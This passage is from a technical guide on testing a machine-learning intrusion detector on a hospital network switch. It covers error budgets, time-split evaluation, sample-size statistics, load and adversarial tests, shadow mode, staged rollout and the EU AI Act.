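The hospital should also estimate the benefit. If one flow in 10,000 is malicious, 720 malicious flows arrive each hour. With a recall of 90%, the switch would stop 648 of them. Since it would also cause 72 legitimate connections to fail, its precision would be 90%. The hospital can then decide whether stopping 648 malicious flows, many of them harmless scans, is worth those 72 failed connections.

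The operator should write these limits down before anyone sees a test result, or the team may adjust them to fit the model it has. The departments that use the network should also agree to them, because they are harmed when the detector blocks legitimate traffic.

### Step 2: Test offline on later traffic

The hospital records its own traffic for eight weeks and divides the recording by date. It trains the model on the first four weeks, sets the thresholds on the fifth and tests on the last three. A random split would mix past and future traffic, so the model could be trained on changes that, in practice, would not have happened yet. Arp and colleagues recommend separating the test data as early as possible, because even scaling the features can leak information from it into training.

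Results from AmLight show how much the split between training and test data can matter. Sahin and colleagues trained four models on sampled data, first with an ordinary 90:10 split and then with the last day held out. The sample contained none of that day's SlowLoris attacks, so those attacks don't affect the scores.

| Model | F1 score, 90:10 split | F1 score, last day held out |
|---|---:|---:|
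| Random forest | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.946 | 0.754 |
| Neural network | 0.994 | no attacks detected |

The neural network did almost as well as the forest in the first test but was useless in the second. Its accuracy on the last day was still 99.4% because nearly all the sampled packets were benign.

The recording also needs attacks. If the attack traffic comes from a public dataset and the benign traffic from the hospital, the model could learn to tell the two networks apart. Arp and colleagues found the same problem in Android malware detection. A classifier called Drebin had a recall of 96.4% when the benign apps came from Google's app store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores, but 84.6% when both came from Google's store. In the mixed-store test, the address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a benign app.

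The hospital should therefore run attacks on its own network, in an isolated part if they could do damage. It should use several machines with different operating systems, and each should also produce benign traffic, so that the model can't identify attacks by which machine sent them. To test for unfamiliar attacks, the hospital should remove one whole attack type from the training data, retrain the model and measure recall on that type, then repeat this for each type. If recall on a type is low, the hospital may still be able to use the detector, but it needs another defence against that attack.

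#### A simple rule as the baseline

Arp and colleagues show why the comparison should include a simple rule. They tested Kitsune, an intrusion detector that calculates 115 features for each packet and passes them through 13 small neural networks. For test traffic, they used one of the recordings published with Kitsune, in which the Mirai botnet infects a Wi-Fi network of three PCs and nine IoT devices.

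Their baseline used only the number of packets in a ten-second window. It takes the lower and upper quartiles of normal traffic, Q₁ and Q₃, and accepts counts between

Q₁ − 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁) and Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁).

If the quartiles are 800 and 1,000 packets, for example, any window with fewer than 500 or more than 1,300 packets counts as an attack. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this rule had a recall of 99.6%, compared with 88.2% for Kitsune.

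In the recording, the attack changed the packet rate so sharply that almost any method could detect it, so this result doesn't make packet counting a good botnet detector. The baseline showed that the test was too easy. If a complicated model had been evaluated alone, its success would have been credited to the model. On a switch, the packet-counting rule would need little more than one counter and two thresholds.

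The hospital should tune the baselines on the same fifth week as the model and give them the same amount of switch memory. It should then compare recall at a false positive rate of 0.001%, because averages over all thresholds include rates that the hospital would never accept.

The operator also needs to check what the model has learned, using an explanation tool such as Trustee if necessary. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* warns that such tools need testing too, for example to see whether their explanations are stable and match what the model does.

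#### How many flows the test needs

Suppose the model labels n independent benign flows and makes no mistakes. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

To claim a false-positive rate below 0.001%, the hospital needs to test 300,000 benign flows without a false alarm. If there are any false alarms, it needs to test more flows to make the same claim.

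| False positives found | 95% upper bound | Flows needed for a bound of 0.001% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,051,000 |

The hospital has to choose the number of flows before the test starts. If it keeps adding flows until the model passes, a poor model is more likely to pass by chance.

A test with the minimum sample will also often reject a good detector. A detector with a true error rate of 0.0005%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of labelling 300,000 flows without an error. With 3 million flows, the hospital can allow up to 20 errors and still claim a rate below 0.001%, and the same detector passes about 92% of the time.

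All these numbers assume independent flows. In reality, flows from one device or application resemble each other, so the model tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. A standard correction multiplies the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of flows per device and ρ measures how similar the errors within a device are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 100 flows per device and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 10.9, so the hospital needs about 3.3 million flows instead of 300,000. If every flow from a device gets the same verdict, it needs 30 million.

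At 2,000 flows a second, 300,000 flows arrive in two and a half minutes. They would probably come from a few hundred busy devices and not include the nightly backup. A longer recording helps because it includes more devices, applications and times of day. For devices that must stay connected, the hospital should test every device model it owns and count the errors for each one separately, since the average error rate could be low even if the detector fails on all its monitors.

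### Step 3: Compare the model with the switch

The switch runs a converted model on features it calculates itself, so it may not reproduce the offline results. The operator should replay the same packets through the original model, a software copy of the switch's tables and registers, and the switch itself. Differences between the original and the copy come from the approximations used to fit the model on the switch. Differences between the copy and the switch suggest a fault, for instance in the parser or the clock.

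Suppose 1,300 verdicts differ between the original model and the switch in a replay of one million flows.

| Cause | Differing verdicts |
|---|---:|
| Threshold moved from 500 to 511 bytes to save table entries | 1,100 |
| Two flows in the same memory slot | 180 |
| Clock returned to zero between two packets | 12 |
| Unknown | 8 |

The hospital can accept the moved threshold if the false positive rate stays within its limit. Shared slots will become more common under load, so the hospital has to examine them in step 4. The clock error needs to be fixed. Sahin and colleagues report the same problem in AmLight's telemetry.

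The eight unexplained differences are enough to fail the test. They are only 0.0008% of the flows, but if all eight are benign flows that the switch labelled as attacks, they use up most of the permitted 0.001%. An unknown fault may also become more common on other traffic.

The replay has to keep the original gaps between packets. Playing the recording faster shortens every gap and changes the timing features, so the hospital should use high speeds only in the load test.

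### Step 4: Fill the memory and the links

RFC 9411 (Balarajah et al.) has useful rules for these tests. It requires an isolated test network and the same device configuration in every test, with the features the operator will use in practice. The device must sit in the path of the traffic and have logging switched on. Testers must also disable fail-open behavior, because otherwise a device that stopped inspecting packets under load could still appear fast.

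They recommend checking that the device detects attacks before measuring its speed. Their test set contains at least 500 serious software vulnerabilities from the past ten years. Many exploits for these vulnerabilities differ from normal traffic only in the packet's contents, which a header-based detector doesn't inspect. The hospital should instead test with attacks that the detector is meant to recognise by their traffic pattern.

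The RFC 9411 test needs two changes for a learned detector. First, the benign traffic should come from recordings of real traffic. A traffic generator usually opens thousands of nearly identical connections, which the model may label as a flood, and the blocked packets would then look like a lack of capacity. Second, the test should include fragmented packets. RFC 9411 leaves them out because they have become rare in ordinary traffic, but DNS amplification attacks can produce many.

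The hospital then runs four tests, each with and without the detector's tables:

- normal traffic alone
- normal traffic with a flood of single-packet flows from forged addresses, which fills the flow table
- the smallest packets at the full speed of the ports
- a flood of short flows that reach a verdict, which loads the path to the control plane

For each test, the operator records packet loss, delay, recall and the false positive rate. It also records the shares of benign flows that received a verdict from the main model, from a fallback model or from neither. Comparing runs with and without the detector shows which losses the detector causes.

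Test floods need to last long enough to measure the false positive rate. At 2,000 benign flows a second, a 35-second flood covers only 70,000 benign flows. Even if the detector flags none of them, the operator can conclude only that the rate is below 0.0043%. Showing that it is below 0.001% takes at least 150 seconds, and longer if the flows come from few devices.

The detector passes if it causes no extra packet loss and stays within the false positive limit in all four tests. Lower recall is acceptable when the switch's memory is full, but the switch must report that the memory is full so the operator knows how much protection remains.

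### Step 5: Attack the detector and break its parts

Arp and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the system works and adapts to it. The operator should therefore give testers the model, its thresholds and its features. If the detector withstands only attackers who lack this information, its protection ends when someone leaks or guesses it.

The test has to cover disruption as well as evasion. Some test packets should look valid to the switch but fail at the receiver. Wang and colleagues, who studied six switch applications, give the example of changing bits in encrypted data and then correcting the checksum.

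| Test | What the testers do | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | pad, delay and split attack traffic | recall stays above that of the simple rule |
| Disruption | send attack traffic with a benign device's address | the device's existing and new connections work |
| Poisoning | add misleading traffic before retraining | the new model still labels a set of checked flows correctly |
| Stopped control plane | end its process while blocks are active | the blocks expire on time |
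| Slow server | delay its answers to escalated flows | flows get the fallback response before users notice |
| Faulty model | install one that is too large or blocks everything | the control plane rejects it before changing a table |
| Restart | turn the switch off and on under load | empty memory counts as "no verdict" |

The switch has to fail the way the operator planned for each kind of traffic, so this test should use the same fail-open setting as normal operation. Fail-open was off in the load test only to make the measurements meaningful.

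An operator should also test turning the detector off. SOL, a framework for cloud servers by Wang and colleagues, lets engineers stop a faulty program and undo its effects without knowing how the program works. A fair test on a switch is to give the written instructions to a night-shift engineer who did not help build the detector, and to measure how long it takes until all blocks are gone and traffic flows normally. The detector fails the test if the engineer has to call a developer.

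### Step 6: Run it in shadow mode

In shadow mode, the switch classifies live traffic but doesn't act on the results. Engineers replace the "drop" action with one that counts the flow and sends a record to the control plane. Four weeks is a sensible minimum because it includes weekly backups, software updates and the end of a month.

Live traffic has no labels, and analysts can't check every flow, but they can check random samples. The hospital's switch handles about 1.21 billion flows in one week. Suppose it flags 60,480 of them as attacks, or 360 an hour. Analysts check a random 400 of the flagged flows and find that 300 are attacks and 100 are benign.

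- The estimated precision is 75%.
- The estimated number of benign flows labelled as attacks is 25% of 60,480, or 15,120 a week. That is 90 an hour.
- With 400 checked flows, the 95% margin of error for the benign share is about 4 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 75 to 105 an hour.

Even the lower end exceeds the limit of 72, so the detector fails. If the sample shows that 67 of the 100 benign flows come from the nightly backup, exempting the backup would leave about 30 wrong verdicts an hour. The hospital then has to test the change on a new week of traffic, because it designed the exemption around the errors in the first week.

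The margin of error again assumes independent flows. If most of the flagged flows come from a few devices, the analysts should group those flows by device and by the part of the tree that produced the verdict, sample every group, and weight the results by group size. This also prevents one noisy machine from dominating the sample.

#### How to label a flow

Analysts checking the switch's verdicts need evidence that the switch doesn't have, because if they judge a flow only by its length and timing, they may repeat the model's mistakes. They can look at server logs, the contents of recorded packets or the programs running on a device, or ask the device's owner. They should also judge each flow without seeing the switch's verdict, and the flows they review should include some that the switch labelled benign.

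Some flows will remain unclear. Arp and colleagues warn against removing uncertain cases from the test data, because that leaves only the easy ones. When testing against the false positive limit, it is safest to count uncertain flows as benign. Some labels become clearer with time, for example when a server that looked harmless turns up on a blocklist two weeks later. Rechecking part of the sample later shows how often this happens.

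At five minutes per flow, 400 flows take about 33 hours. An operator without that much time can't know how often the switch would block legitimate traffic, and should limit the detector to raising alerts or lowering a flow's priority.

#### Why recall needs planted attacks

Random sampling gives a poor estimate of how many attacks the switch misses. Suppose the analysts also check 3,000 random flows that the switch labelled benign and find no attacks. The upper bound on the share of benign-labelled flows that are attacks is then 0.1%, or 1.2 million flows in the week. The switch found about 45,000 attack flows, so its recall could be anywhere between 4% and 100%.

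Real floods are also too infrequent to measure recall precisely in a short trial. AmLight detected 193 major and 346 smaller DDoS attacks between March 2020 and the study in 2024, or about one every three days. A similar network would have about nine attacks in four weeks of shadow mode. Even if the detector recognised all nine, the 95% lower bound on its per-attack recall would be only 72%.

The hospital should therefore launch its own attacks during shadow mode, on machines set up for the purpose. If the switch detects 300 out of 300 independent attempts, its recall for this kind of attack is at least 99% with 95% confidence. That figure applies only to the tools and settings in the test, so the attempts should vary them. Flows that another security system reports as malicious are a useful addition, since they include attacks the testers didn't think of.

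### Step 7: Block a small share of traffic

Shadow mode drops no packets, so an operator can observe the effects of blocking only by blocking some live traffic. When a switch drops packets, clients retry, applications move to other servers and attackers change their methods. The detector also sees less of each flow, because a blocked connection stops producing normal packets.

The hospital starts the trial with 1% of its devices, chosen by a hash of their addresses, and leaves out those that must stay connected. Choosing devices rather than single flows makes complaints easier to trace, because either all of a device's flows are in the trial or none are. If the hospital planned to drop flows, it can lower their priority first.

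EnvelopeTC, the congestion-control system, also starts with a small part of the traffic. Its model takes over only once its predictions reach a set accuracy. Jia and colleagues note that narrow limits reduce risk and make rollback easier, while wide ones let the system react faster to changes. That favours starting with narrow limits and widening them as evidence accumulates.

Counting failed connections reveals only severe faults in the detector. A trial on 1% of the hospital's traffic covers 72,000 new flows an hour. If 1% of connections fail anyway, the hospital can expect 720 failures an hour, with a standard deviation of about 27 if the failures are independent. Chance alone would rarely trigger a rollback limit of 830, but the detector would have to block about 110 legitimate connections an hour to reach that limit. This is a false positive rate of 0.15%, or 150 times the permitted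 rate.

The number of blocks is a more sensitive signal because the switch can count them exactly. In shadow mode, the detector labelled 360 flows an hour as attacks, so the trial should produce about four blocks an hour. The hospital could return to shadow mode automatically if blocks reach 20 an hour. A real flood would also trigger this limit, but the other defences are still in place during a small trial.

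An operator should test the rollback before it is needed, by installing a model that blocks everything on a few test machines. If rollback takes ten seconds, such a model would block about 200 flows with 1% of traffic in the trial, almost three hours' worth of the permitted errors. With all traffic, it would block 20,000, or more than 11 days' worth. The trial can therefore grow only if rollback is fast enough for the next stage. The stages are 1%, 10%, 50% and finally all eligible devices, and each should last at least a week.

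### Step 8: Monitor, retrain and withdraw

The results of the first seven steps apply only to the model, program and traffic tested, so the hospital should keep checking about 100 flagged flows a week, which takes an analyst roughly one working day, and plant test attacks every day. For precisions near 75%, a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so it makes sense to combine four weeks of samples before drawing conclusions about small changes. Drift signals, such as a change in the distribution of packet lengths, are a reason to check a larger sample immediately.

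The hospital sets the conditions for action in advance.

| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| Recall on planted attacks falls below its limit | retrain |
| Traffic changes, but checked verdicts remain correct | keep the model and check more flows |
| Estimated wrong blocks exceed 72 an hour | return to shadow mode, then retrain |
| The switch blocks a device that must stay connected | return to shadow mode and look for the cause |
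| The simple rule now performs as well as the model | withdraw the model and use the rule |
| Nobody has time to check the samples | stop automatic blocking |

An operator should treat a retrained model as a new one, repeating the offline test and the comparison with the switch before running it briefly in shadow mode. If engineers change the program's features or tables, the operator must also repeat the load and failure tests.

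A system like Caravan can retrain in less than a second, so an operator can test the retraining process as a whole but has to rely on automatic checks for each new model. A reasonable minimum is a fixed set of flows with verified labels that includes every important device and known attack. The control plane installs the new model only if it labels all the important devices correctly and recognises at least as many attacks as the old one. Until the system has worked on the operator's own network for months, the operator should limit its response to lowering traffic's priority or raising alerts.

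### Does the EU AI Act apply?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to manage risks and keep records, among other duties. One high-risk category covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55* reproduces the passage that defines this infrastructure by reference to an earlier directive, whose list includes internet exchange points and public communications networks. An internet provider's switch may well therefore be part of critical digital infrastructure.

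That alone doesn't make the detector high-risk, because it must also be a safety component. Recital 55 states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. The European Commission's example of a system that does qualify is a fire alarm control system in a cloud computing centre, because it directly protects the building and people. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a review of the Commission's draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, also says that AI used only for cybersecurity falls outside the critical infrastructure category.

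A detector that only recognises and blocks attacks is therefore most likely not high-risk under this category. This is less certain for a hospital. A 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, revised the definition of a safety component. Its explanatory text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, limits the term to systems that could harm the health and safety of people or property. But the new definition, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, still includes components whose failure endangers health and safety, even if protecting people isn't their purpose.

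A detector that could cut off patient monitors might fit those words. The recital supports the opposite reading, but recitals help to interpret a law and don't override its articles. McCann FitzGerald also notes that a system outside the infrastructure category can still be high-risk if it forms part of certain regulated products. A hospital should take legal advice before it relies on the cybersecurity exclusion, especially if the model also manages ordinary traffic and so no longer serves cybersecurity alone.

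The duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.
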